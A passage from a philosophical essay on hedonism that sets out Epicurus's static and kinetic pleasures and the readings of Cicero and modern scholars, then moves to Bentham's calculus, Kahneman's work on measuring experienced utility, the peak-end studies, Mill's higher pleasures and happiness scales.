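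The word for delight, *euphrosynē*, is also puzzling because it shares a root with Greek words for the mind, yet Epicurus seems to use it for a bodily pleasure. He seems to pair a mental example with a bodily one twice, calm with painlessness and joy with delight. Wolfsdorf answers with a survey of Greek usage, which found that only Plato used the word for intellectual pleasures before Epicurus. Other authors used it mostly for feasting, drinking and dancing, and a later Epicurean, Diogenes of Oenoanda, used it for the pleasure of a wet dream.

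Most of the remaining detail comes from Cicero, who wrote *On Ends* in 45 BCE, more than two centuries after Epicurus died. In Book I a Roman Epicurean called Torquatus explains the theory, and in Book II Cicero, speaking as himself, attacks it. Cicero was well informed, having heard two leading Epicureans lecture, but he was hostile to Epicureanism. Nikolsky (2001), in *Epicurus On Pleasure*, points out that besides Cicero only Diogenes Laertius and Athenaeus, both later writers, mention two kinds of pleasure. Neither Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into Latin verse, nor Plutarch, who wrote against it at length, does.

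### From desire to the limit of pleasure

Epicurus starts with desires, because wanting something and not having it can hurt. He sorts them into three classes, and an ancient note on his maxims supplies the examples:

- Some desires are natural and necessary, such as wanting a drink when thirsty. We need to satisfy some of these to be happy, some to keep the body comfortable and some to stay alive.
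- Some are natural but not necessary, such as wanting expensive food.
- Some are groundless, such as wanting a statue in one's honour.

A thirsty person needs only so much water, and water is easy to get, but someone who wants fame can always want more of it. Epicurus therefore advises Menoeceus to get used to plain food and to drop groundless desires, such as the desire for fame, by giving up the false beliefs behind them. He still recommends enjoying luxuries when they come along, and he thinks the people who need them least enjoy them most.

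Epicurus thinks the mind needs more attention than the body, because the body suffers only from what is happening to it now, while the mind also suffers over the past and the future. He considers fear of the gods and fear of death the worst mental pains. He responds to the fear of death by arguing that good and bad require sentience and that death ends sentience, so being dead is neither good nor bad for anyone.

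Suppose someone has removed both bodily want and mental fear. To show that she is now enjoying pleasure and not merely free of pain, Epicurus has to deny that there is a neutral state between the two. In *Book I* Torquatus argues for this roughly as follows:

1. When we are released from pain, we are glad to be free of it.
2. Whatever makes us glad is a pleasure.
3. So freedom from pain is a pleasure.

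The second step confuses a pleasure with its cause. An inheritance makes the heir glad but isn't itself a pleasure. Gladness at the end of a toothache also wears off, and a week later most people have stopped noticing that their teeth don't hurt. Torquatus adds that anyone aware of his own condition must be feeling either pleasure or pain, but his opponents deny this. His best argument is that losing a pleasure does not by itself distress us, but we are glad to lose a pain even when no active pleasure replaces it. This suggests that freedom from pain is worth a great deal, though that doesn't make it a pleasure.

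Epicurus also has to show that this pleasure is the greatest possible. He gives Menoeceus a reason that depends on need:

1. We need pleasure only when we are in pain because we lack it.
2. Someone with no pain in body or mind is not in pain for lack of anything.
3. So she has no need of any further pleasure.

If this argument works, hedonists can answer Plato's and Aristotle's objection that adding wisdom improves a pleasant life, because nothing can be added to a pleasure that has reached its limit. Nikolsky thinks Epicurus introduced the limit partly to answer another of Plato's charges, that hedonists can enjoy themselves only while some desire remains unsatisfied, and so are like people condemned to fill leaky jars day and night.

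However, someone who needs nothing more can still be better off with more. A person who has eaten enough may enjoy hearing a friend sing after dinner, though she would not have suffered without the song. To conclude that pleasure has an upper limit, Epicurus has to assume that a pleasure does us good only by meeting a need. This is the most doubtful step in the theory, and his surviving writings give no separate argument for it.

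### A thirsty drinker

A thirsty farm worker drinks water until her thirst is gone. An hour later, wanting nothing, she tastes a fine wine. In Book II of *De Finibus*, Cicero asks Torquatus about drinking when thirsty, and Torquatus answers that quenching thirst is a kinetic pleasure, whereas having quenched it is a static one.

Many scholars, including Cyril Bailey, Long and Sedley, and James Warren, take this answer at face value. On their reading, the worker has a kinetic pleasure while the water restores her body to its natural state, and a static pleasure once it has done so. They also allow for kinetic pleasures afterwards, such as the taste of the wine. This reading seems to conflict with the third *Principal Doctrine*, where Epicurus says that wherever pleasure is present, there is no pain for as long as it lasts. Halfway through her cup of water, the worker is enjoying the drink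 but still feels the pain of thirst.

Carlo Diano, followed by John Rist, tried to resolve this contradiction by distinguishing parts of the body. The worker's palate is healthy and free of pain, so she can enjoy the water there while her stomach still hurts. As the water reaches other parts of her body, they pass from pain to static pleasure. Kinetic pleasure is then always a variation within a part that is already free from pain, never the removal of pain. This fits the eighteenth *Principal Doctrine* and Lucretius's claim that the pleasure of eating belongs to the palate and stops once the food has gone down the throat.

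But Cicero mentions only quenching thirst and having quenched it, not separate organs. Nikolsky adds that Lucretius gives Diano less support than it seems. Lucretius says there is *no* pleasure once the food has gone down, whereas on Diano's reading a healthy palate should go on enjoying static pleasure. Long and Sedley think the passage is only about taste and leaves open whether filling an empty stomach is pleasant. Wolfsdorf replies that on their interpretation Lucretius would be telling readers that people stop tasting food after they swallow it, which is obvious.

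Wolfsdorf sides with Diano and explains the puzzling word *energeia* through Aristotle, who coined it. Aristotle distinguished having a power in working order from using it. A person with good eyesight, for example, still has it when her eyes are closed. Wolfsdorf suggests that static pleasure is the sound condition of our powers of sense and thought, and that kinetic pleasure is their smooth exercise. On this reading, the healthy condition of the worker's palate is a static pleasure, and kinetic pleasure begins when wine touches it. Aristotle also held that someone who drinks when thirsty gets her pleasure from tasting and not from the refilling, which only reduces the pain. Wolfsdorf concedes that Torquatus's answer about thirst, read naturally, is about the refilling, and concludes that Torquatus spoke imprecisely.

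*Epicurus' "Kinetic" and "Katastematic" Pleasures. A Reappraisal* (2015) instead argues that a pleasure is static if it involves removing pain or having removed it, and kinetic if it is unnecessary. Drinking when thirsty and no longer being thirsty are then both static pleasures, while the unnecessary pleasure of wine is kinetic. Gabriele Giannantoni had proposed something similar in 1984, connecting static pleasure with necessary desires and kinetic pleasure with natural but unnecessary ones. Dividing pleasures in the same way as desires makes the theory much neater and explains why Epicurus thought that luxuries add only variety. But it also implies that Torquatus must have been wrong, and not just imprecise, when he called quenching one's thirst kinetic.

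Justin Gosling and C. C. W. Taylor doubt that the distinction mattered to Epicurus. They cite his remark, in the lost work *On the End*, that he could not conceive of the good if he took away the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and sight. They argue that if he had thought of painless calm as a separate and greater pleasure, he would have known what good remained. Wolfsdorf answers that Epicurus meant only that the pleasures of the senses reveal the healthy condition on which they depend. That is possible, but it reads a lot into the remark.

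Nikolsky goes further and argues that Epicurus recognised only one kind of pleasure, which he described as both a process and its result. In the process, something acts on the body or mind in a way that suits it, and the result is a state without pain. Someone who isn't cold is warm, and feels the warmth. For the worker, drinking and no longer being thirsty are the process and the result of a single pleasure, and the wine gives her no greater pleasure than the water did. Nikolsky takes the sentence from *On Choices* to describe a painless condition and the soul's joyful response to it, which always occur together.

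Nikolsky blames what he considers a mistaken division on followers of Carneades, the head of Plato's Academy in the second century BCE. Carneades had classified every possible view of the highest good. Aristippus chose pleasure, Hieronymus of Rhodes chose freedom from pain, and Epicurus was a convenient example of someone who combined them. Cicero does present Epicurus in this way. But Nikolsky's explanation works less well for the sentence from *On Choices*, since there Epicurus himself calls calm and painlessness static *pleasures*. Metrodorus's words are more ambiguous. In Hicks's translation he refers to two "species" of pleasure, but Wolfsdorf translates him as saying that we conceive of pleasure both as kinetic and as static, which Nikolsky could accept.

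| Reading | Drinking while thirsty | No longer thirsty | Fine wine, without thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration (Bailey, Long and Sedley, Warren) | Kinetic | Static | Kinetic |
| Variation (Diano, Rist, Wolfsdorf) | Kinetic in the palate, with static pleasure spreading as thirst goes | Static | Kinetic |
| Necessary or not (*A Reappraisal*) | Static | Static | Kinetic |
| One pleasure (Nikolsky) | One pleasure, seen as a process | The same pleasure, seen as a result | Another pleasure, no greater |

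No reading fits all the evidence, because Torquatus's answer about thirst is hard to reconcile with the third *Principal Doctrine*. The disagreement matters less for the value of a life than one might expect, since on every reading the wine does not increase the worker's pleasure.

### Sleepers and corpses

The Cyrenaics, followers of Aristippus, were the rival hedonists of Epicurus's day. They held that pleasure is a smooth motion and pain a rough one, that some intermediate states are neither, and that bodily pleasures are better than mental ones. For them, the ultimate end was the particular pleasure one is having. They valued happiness, the sum of such pleasures past and future, only for the sake of the pleasures in it. Diogenes Laertius reports their objection to Epicurus that someone who merely lacks pain is in the condition of a person asleep, and Clement of Alexandria preserves a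 version that compares this condition to that of a corpse.

Epicurus has a good answer to the objection that a corpse is also free of pain. He holds that good and bad require sentience, so a corpse has no pleasure. The same goes for a person in dreamless sleep. Static pleasure must therefore be something in the life of a conscious being, not just the absence of pain.

Epicurus's premise that nothing is good without sentience does not imply that sentience without pain is good. To answer the Cyrenaics fully, an Epicurean must say what someone who is awake and free of pain is enjoying. The obvious suggestions are that she remembers good times, looks forward to the future without fear, and likes the company of her friends. Torquatus illustrates the best life with a man who has "numerous and vivid pleasures alike of body and of mind". But these look like kinetic pleasures. If they distinguish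 the happy person from someone asleep, calm alone is not what makes her life pleasant.

Wenham thinks the problem comes from Cicero, who assumed that static pleasure has no feeling of its own. Jeffrey Purinton, a modern scholar, likewise writes that static pleasures "don't feel like anything", and concludes that they please us only when the mind takes a favourable attitude to them. Wenham objects that Epicurus told Menoeceus to judge every good by feeling, which would be impossible if nobody could feel the highest good. Wenham thinks that Epicurus held a felt-quality theory, and that being free from pain feels good in itself.

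This makes Epicurus more consistent, but it also lets people test his view by asking themselves how they feel when they are well and have nothing on their minds. Some will report a quiet sense of ease, especially if they have recently been ill. Others will find nothing in particular, and it is hard to believe that they are overlooking the greatest pleasure possible. Treating static pleasure as an attitude avoids this problem, since someone can be pleased that nothing hurts without having any special sensation. But then people who never think about their good health get no pleasure from it.

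### Two things under one name

Cicero's main complaint in *Book II* is that Epicurus uses one word for two different things. He says that everyone who speaks Greek or Latin uses "pleasure" to mean an agreeable stirring of the senses or a gladness of the mind. A man eating a good dinner feels pleasure and a man on the rack feels pain, but Cicero says that he feels neither as he talks, and supposes that Torquatus doesn't either. He asks whether a man who isn't thirsty, and is mixing a drink for someone else, feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus calls a halt to the questions and complains about quibbles.

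He could have done better. The thirsty man may notice his pleasure more because it contrasts with the discomfort he just felt, as a room seems brighter to someone coming in from the dark. It doesn't follow that he is better off than the man with the jug, who was never thirsty. Most people would rather not be thirsty than be thirsty and then drink, at least if the thirst is bad enough.

This reply supports Epicurus's ranking of the two men but not his claim that both are feeling pleasure. Cicero tells Epicurus to choose. He could agree with Aristippus that only active enjoyment is the good, or with Hieronymus that only freedom from pain is, in which case he should stop using the word "pleasure". Or he could admit to having two ultimate goods, as several respected philosophers did. Wolfsdorf replies on Epicurus's behalf that static and kinetic pleasures are both free from pain, and that for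 Epicurus this is what makes something a pleasure. This may be right about what Epicurus thought, but as an answer to Cicero it assumes what he disputes, that being free from pain is enough to make something a pleasure.

Cicero also asks why, if feeling no pain is the greatest pleasure, feeling no pleasure isn't the greatest pain. His Epicurean replies that the opposite of pain is the absence of pain, not pleasure. This reply is very close to Hieronymus's view.

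### Chrysippus's hand

Torquatus tells Cicero about a statue in Athens of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, sitting with one hand held out. The gesture stood for an argument Chrysippus was fond of:

1. If pleasure were a good, your hand would want it.
2. Your hand, as it is now, wants nothing.
3. So pleasure is not a good.

Torquatus thinks this is a fair objection to the Cyrenaics. If pleasure were only a tickling of the senses, a hand at rest would lack it and ought to want it. But if being without pain is itself the highest pleasure, the hand wants nothing because it already has what is good for it. We don't feel the lack of what we have, so the first premise is false.

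The reply works, but a Cyrenaic could have answered Chrysippus without any theory of static pleasure, by saying that a hand has no wants and that a person may fail to want something that would be good for her. Torquatus accepts too readily that whatever a creature does not miss would do it no good. Cicero sees that this creates a problem for Epicurus, who says he cannot even conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, hearing and the rest, though on his own theory someone free from pain does not need them.

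### A ceiling instead of a sum

The practical effect of Epicurus's limit is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose again that one unit of active pleasure makes up for one unit of pain. An ordinary hedonist's sum for an hour then has no upper limit, whereas an Epicurean gives a painless hour the maximum, say 10, and takes off a point for each unit of pain. If *a* is the amount of active pleasure in an hour and *p* the amount of pain, one way to write this is

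value of an hour = min(10, 10 − *p* + *a*).

In the formula, active pleasure can offset pain felt in the same hour, but it can never raise the score above 10. The offset follows Epicurus, who wrote to his friend Idomeneus on his deathbed that the pains in his bladder and bowels could not have been worse, but that his joy at remembering their conversations outweighed them. Epicurus left no formula himself, so this one simplifies his view.

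Here are three ways to spend two hours, leaving out any pleasure in the taste of the bread:

| | First hour | Second hour | Open-ended sum | With a ceiling of 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and water | No active pleasure, no pain | The same | 0 | 20 |
| Banquet, then indigestion | 30 units of pleasure | 5 units of pain | 25 | 15 |
| Banquet, no indigestion | 30 units of pleasure | No pain | 30 | 20 |

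If pleasure is summed without a ceiling, even the banquet with indigestion is far better than bread and water. With a ceiling, it is worse, because the extra pleasure of the first hour doesn't count and so can't offset the pain of the second. A banquet without indigestion is then exactly as good as bread and water. Epicurus similarly tells Menoeceus that plain food gives as much pleasure as an expensive diet once hunger has gone.

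The ceiling also changes the order of the three invented lives. If their pleasures and pains never coincide, each falls short of the maximum by the week's units of pain, which were 5 for Tomas, 40 for Ines and 45 for Ruth. Tomas therefore moves ahead of Ines into first place. Epicurus might not envy Tomas, who has no close friends. According to Torquatus in *Book I*, Epicurus held that wisdom has found no greater means to happiness than friendship. But he has to justify friendship by the security and joy it brings, and if Tomas already feels secure, more joy can't improve his score.

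Two passages complicate this picture. Diogenes Laertius says that Epicureans distinguished the happiness of the gods, which nothing can increase, from another kind that rises and falls as pleasures come and go. The second kind may belong to people who have not yet reached the limit, since Epicurus promises Menoeceus that he too can "live as a god among men". The nineteenth *Principal Doctrine* is harder to fit in, because Epicurus denies there that endless time would contain more pleasure than limited time. If each painless hour were worth 10, a longer painless life would have a higher total. So he can't have been adding up hours, and must have thought that a life could be complete at any length.

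Many readers will find it hard to accept that music adds nothing to a painless afternoon. An Epicurean can reply that the afternoon would become boring without music, and that boredom is a mild pain. This explains many cases but not all. People who are perfectly content still prefer one pleasant thing to another, and they seldom think that the only point of a great concert is to prevent boredom.

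### Tranquilism

Lukas Gloor defended a similar theory in *Tranquilism* (2017), an essay for the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering. Gloor holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be if the person having it feels no need for it to be different. He calls such a need a craving. Someone absorbed in a concert and someone sitting quietly on a bench, wanting nothing, then have equally good experiences. On this view, pleasure is useful because it keeps cravings away.

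Gloor doesn't call contentment a pleasure, so he is closer to Hieronymus than to Epicurus, and Cicero's complaint about names doesn't apply to him. He also gives craving the role that Epicurus gave pain, so on his view a pain that someone doesn't mind at all does her no harm. He restricts his claim to the value of experiences. People can also have goals, such as seeing the world or raising a family, which may give them reasons to act that don't depend on how they feel from moment to moment.

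Ordinary hedonists reply that the goodness of pleasure seems as plain in experience as the badness of pain. The person on the bench might gladly accept a ticket to the concert without having felt any unease beforehand. Gloor can say that this person has a goal of hearing good music, or that the offer creates a small craving. The first explanation leaves it unclear why the person should have that goal if the concert would not improve their experience. The second seems intended mainly to save the theory.

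A more serious objection to tranquilism is that if the best possible experience is merely one with nothing wrong with it, then in terms of experience an empty world is no worse than a world of contented people. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to the view that our only duty is to reduce suffering. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly, which that view seems to oblige the ruler to use. Gloor can object that the ruler would be overriding everyone's goals, but the value of their experiences gives him no reason to object.

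Epicurus would object, since he tells Menoeceus that it is foolish to say that it is best never to have been born, and asks why anyone who believes this stays alive. He can add that an empty world contains nothing good, because good requires sentience, while a calm life contains the greatest pleasure. But this answer works only if painless calm is a pleasure, which Cicero denied.

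## Measuring pleasure and adding it up

Most hedonists reject Epicurus's upper limit on pleasure, so they need a way to measure how much pleasure a life contains. Bentham gave the classic method in chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote it for legislators, who he thought use pleasures and pains as instruments and so need to know the value of each.

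### Bentham's calculus

Bentham lists seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain:

- Intensity, or how strong it is.
- Duration, or how long it lasts.
- Certainty, or how likely it is to occur.
- Propinquity, or how soon it will come.
- Fecundity, or the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow.
- Purity, or the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow.
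- Extent, or the number of people who feel it.

To judge an act, one adds up the immediate and later pleasures it brings a single person and subtracts the immediate and later pains. One then does the same for everyone else the act affects and adds up the balances.

Suppose Ines is thinking of giving a party for her staff. She expects 20 units of pleasure from the party and 5 units of pain from making a speech. There is an even chance that a new friendship will bring her 10 units of pleasure later, and she will certainly have a hangover that brings 8 units of pain. Her balance is 20 − 5 + (½ × 10) − 8 = 12. If ten cooks and waiters each gain 4 units and a sleepless neighbour loses 15, the total for everyone is 12 + 40 − 15 = 37.

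Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, only to keep the method in mind. He thought people already reasoned this way about property, since they value land more highly the longer they will own it, the more certain they are to get it, and the sooner they will get it. But he admitted that they leave out intensity, because it depends on what each owner does with the land. His example supports only the parts of the calculus that are easy to measure, and he doesn't explain how Ines could arrive at 20 for the party and 8 for the hangover.

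Propinquity, or nearness in time, is also a questionable item on the list. A toothache next year will hurt as much as the same toothache tomorrow, and if it is less likely to happen, the list already accounts for that under certainty.

### The area under a curve

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that continually recorded how much pleasure a person was feeling and drew the result as a curve. The person's happiness over any period would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned this idea into a formal theory. Let *u*(*t*) be a person's momentary utility at time *t*, a number that is positive when the experience is pleasant and negative when it is unpleasant. The total for a life of length *T* is

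*H* = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) *dt*.

When the level stays constant, the integral is the level multiplied by the time. An hour at 4 followed by two hours at −1 comes to 4 − 2 = 2.

This is the simplest full specification of hedonistic value for a single life. It makes four assumptions:

- There is a real zero, an experience that is neither good nor bad.
- The units are equal, so going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8.
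- Every moment has the same weight, whether it comes early or late.
- Pleasure and pain are on one scale, so an hour at 3 exactly makes up for an hour at −3.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend the idea of a real zero by comparing pleasure with temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, after a while neither hand feels hot or cold, so the neutral feeling is the same although the water is different. But they also say that a scale from very hot to very cold is two scales that meet at a neutral point, and that pleasure and distress are similar. In *Objective happiness* (1999), Kahneman adds that separate systems appear to register good and bad. Two scales can share a zero and still have different units, so we could find the zero and still not know how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

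Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive the equal weighting of moments from three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral period to an experience does not change its total value.
2. Raising momentary utility at any point never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) *dt*, where *v* is a function that never decreases and *v*(0) = 0. The order of the moments makes no difference. The raw scores don't need equal units, because *v* converts them to a scale that has equal units. For example, if one hour at a raw score of 6 is exactly as good as three hours at 2, then *v*(6) must be three times *v*(2). To find *v*, someone has to judge how long a mild pleasure must last to be as good as a strong one, and careful people may disagree.

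The third axiom is the most doubtful. It implies that an improving life is no better than a declining one made up of the same moments in reverse. The axiom still allows earlier events to affect later feelings. A long walk is less fun after a morning of tennis, for example, but the afternoon's scores already reflect this. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find stretches of life that meet the theory's conditions, which would limit its use. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply the theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard.

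### Same moments, different winner

Ines's weekly 90 units of pleasure and 40 of pain could come from 15 hours at level 6 and 20 hours at level −2, with the rest of her time neutral. Tomas's 40 units of pleasure and 5 of pain could come from 20 hours at level 2 and 5 hours at level −1. Subtracting pain from pleasure leaves Ines with 50 units and Tomas with 35.

Suppose someone relabels level 6 as level 4. The order of any two moments stays the same, because Ines's best hours are still better than every other hour in either life. But her total falls to 60 − 40 = 20, so Tomas now has the higher total.

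Moving the zero can't reverse this comparison, because it adds the same amount to two weeks of equal length. But it can matter when lives differ in length. Suppose Ines lives for 60 years and Tomas for 80, all their weeks are like these, and each week has 112 waking hours. If the hours they scored as 0 were in fact slightly pleasant, so the true zero is a quarter of a unit lower, each waking hour gains 0.25 and each week gains 28.

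| | Ines | Tomas | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, original scores | 50 | 35 | Ines |
| One week, level 6 relabelled as 4 | 20 | 35 | Tomas |
| Whole life, original scores | 156,000 | 145,600 | Ines |
| Whole life, zero lowered by 0.25 | 243,360 | 262,080 | Tomas |

Even a shift of 0.1 would put Tomas ahead over a whole life. Epicurus and Cicero disagreed about whether painless calm was the greatest pleasure or no pleasure at all, so a hedonist can hardly assume such a precise zero point.

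The position of the zero doesn't matter when comparing averages, because moving it changes every average equally. In *Objective happiness* Kahneman recommends the integral for single episodes but defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average. But an average ignores length. Ten extra pleasant years would lower Ines's average if they were slightly less pleasant than the rest, yet few people would think they made her life worse.

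### What people remember

Researchers have no machine like Edgeworth's, so they usually ask people how they feel now or how they felt earlier. Asking afterwards is easier, but people do not remember the sum of what they felt from moment to moment.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this with cold water. In one trial, 32 male students each kept one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed it to about 15°C. Most still found this unpleasant, but less so. Half the students had the short trial first. All the students rated their discomfort throughout on a dial from 0 to 14, and later chose which trial to repeat.

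The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. One student, after comparing how long the trials had lasted, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The samples are small, but the result is hard to explain as a sensible preference.

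Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, which predicts that people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. Suppose that discomfort stays at 8 for a minute and then, in the long trial, falls steadily to 6 over the next 30 seconds (figures rounded from the students' readings). The short trial adds up to 8 × 60 = 480 units of discomfort and the long one to 480 + (7 × 30) = 690. But the peak-end score is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6)/2 = 7 for the long one, so people remember the long one as less bad.

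The rule implies duration neglect, meaning that the length of an experience has little effect on how people later judge it. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found both patterns in patients having a colonoscopy. The patients rated their pain every minute and later judged how much they had felt in total. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, these judgements correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although some procedures took much longer than others.

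Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurt less than the earlier part. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 per cent came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. This difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories and test results.

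The trial is stronger evidence for duration neglect than for the exact peak-end formula. Patients' ratings of remembered discomfort correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) taken separately, and hardly at all with duration (0.10). The experiments also involved short episodes in which people were mostly passive. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter more when an episode lasts much longer or shorter than people thought it would.

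### The experience or the verdict

When someone's memory of an experience differs from how it felt at the time, a hedonist has good reason to go by how it felt. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he has no preference between the toasters. The shocks clearly matter, even though they don't affect his preference.

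Memories can still affect how much pleasure and pain people feel. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may dread the next one less and be more willing to go back, and the next examination may find a cancer early. These benefits are good reasons to prolong a procedure by a minute, but they come from later experiences, which the integral already counts. The students in the cold-water experiment got no such benefit from choosing the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have left a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel.

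People are plausibly entitled to care how a marriage or a career goes as a whole, including how it ends, and this may lend support to life-satisfaction surveys, in which people judge their whole lives. The same claim is much less plausible for 90 seconds in cold water, and the students don't seem to have valued the ending for its own sake. In other studies, people who saw a short and a long trial described side by side almost always preferred the short one.

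To avoid relying on memory, researchers can prompt people at intervals to record how they feel. They can also ask separately how long an experience lasted and how intense it was on average, then multiply the answers. Either method estimates total pleasure over time better than a single overall rating does, but neither establishes that the units of intensity are equal.

### Higher and lower pleasures

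Mill thought that Bentham's list covered only the quantity of pleasure and left out its quality. Critics had called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine, because it seemed to put reading poetry on a level with wallowing in mud. Mill answered that the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling are of higher quality than those of the body.

Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is higher by asking people who know both. In his view, if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality.

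Competent judges have to rely on memory, so they may make the same mistake as the students in the cold-water experiment, who had also tried both options. The 69 per cent who preferred the worse experience fall short of "almost all", but they show that a clear majority of experienced judges can prefer the worse of two experiences. Mill said that people who know both kinds of pleasure and choose the lower have lost their capacity for the higher. That is sometimes true, but if it is the answer to every such case, no number of well-read people choosing drink over poetry could be evidence against ranking poetry higher.

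A more basic objection is that Mill's judges must either find poetry more pleasant than drinking or prefer it for some other reason. If they find it more pleasant, higher quality just means more pleasure, and Bentham could have agreed. If they prefer it because it is nobler or more truthful, something besides pleasure is good, and Mill has given up hedonism.

Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that this objection overlooks another possibility. On his reading, quality and quantity are separate properties of a pleasure, and people can trade one for the other, as they do with wine. One glass of good wine may be worth more than two glasses of poor wine, but not more than a whole case of it. The value of a pleasure might then be its quality multiplied by its intensity and duration. This is how Ruth came out ahead of Ines and Tomas when all her pleasures counted double.

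Mill's view that some pleasures are higher in quality than others is still hedonism only if a pleasure's quality depends solely on how it feels. Suppose two students each feel the delight of understanding a proof, but one proof contains a mistake that neither will ever notice. If the two experiences feel exactly alike, a hedonist must give them the same quality. Anyone who gives the student with the sound proof a higher score is counting knowledge as a good. Even if quality depends only on feeling, Mill can no longer say that more pleasure is always better.

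Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, argue that recent neuroscience counts against Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Such evidence could undermine the idea that the brain produces two fundamentally different kinds of pleasure. It is less relevant to Saunders's interpretation of Mill, which doesn't require two kinds. It also can't show by itself that the pleasures of chess and chocolate are equally valuable.

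### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) describes a thought experiment in which you are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn's life is full of music and success. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like a person "floating very drunk in a warm bath". When you choose Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like, though Haydn's will still end at 77.

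Suppose Haydn's life is worth 1,000 units a year and the oyster's is worth 1. Haydn's total over 77 years is then 77,000, so if the oyster lives for more than 77,000 years, the integral is larger for its life than for his. Giving Haydn a higher score only increases the number of years the oyster needs, because any constant positive level adds up to more than any finite total if it lasts long enough.

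The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted this sort of conclusion about an oyster. Evidence on duration neglect gives him some support, since people comparing the two lives may picture a typical moment of each and barely consider how long each life lasts. However, people do consider duration when someone draws their attention to it, as Crisp's angel does. Many readers who think hard about a million years of the oyster's life still choose Haydn's.

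Kraut (2024) thinks that McTaggart overlooked the possibility that goods belong to different orders of value. On this view, enough of the goods that only humans can have is better than any amount of an oyster's pleasure. Mill seems to say something similar when he writes that people would not exchange some pleasures for any quantity of another.

It is hard to say where the higher order begins. A series of lives could start with Haydn's and end with the oyster's, with each life slightly less refined than the one before and a thousand times longer. If each life is better than the one before it, the oyster's is better than Haydn's. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must say that at some step a slight loss of refinement outweighs any increase in length, even though the two lives feel almost the same.

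Saunders rejects the view that higher pleasures outrank any amount of lower ones, but thinks his reading still lets Mill answer Crisp. A fixed rate of exchange between higher and lower pleasures would not be enough, since a long enough oyster life would make up the difference. Extra years of the oyster's life would also have to add less and less value. If the first century were worth 100 units and each later century half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 200. But then the oyster's thousandth century would be worth almost nothing, although it feels exactly like the first, so equally pleasant moments would no longer count equally.

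Ranking lives by their average pleasure is too simple a solution. It ranks Haydn's life above the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, but it also ranks a life of a single day, as pleasant as Haydn's best, above both.

### One person's six and another's

Bentham's last step, adding up the balances of different people, requires that one unit of Ines's pleasure equal one unit of Tomas's. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin see some evidence for a common scale in the colonoscopy studies. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. So people can tell fairly well who is suffering more. But a correlation doesn't show that different people's units are the same size. A patient who felt everything twice as strongly as another, but had also known much worse pain and so set a higher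 standard for "extreme", might give the same scores.

Economists have argued over a related problem in happiness surveys, which ask many people to choose between answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) argues that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. In one of its examples, the answers are as follows:

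| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

If the answers are scored 2, 1 and 0, group A has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60. But each answer covers a range of feelings. Bond and Lang assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and they set the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1. Group B then has the higher average, −0.14 against −0.18. Fewer people in group A gave the middle answer, which implies a wider spread, so its unhappy members are probably less happy than group B's.

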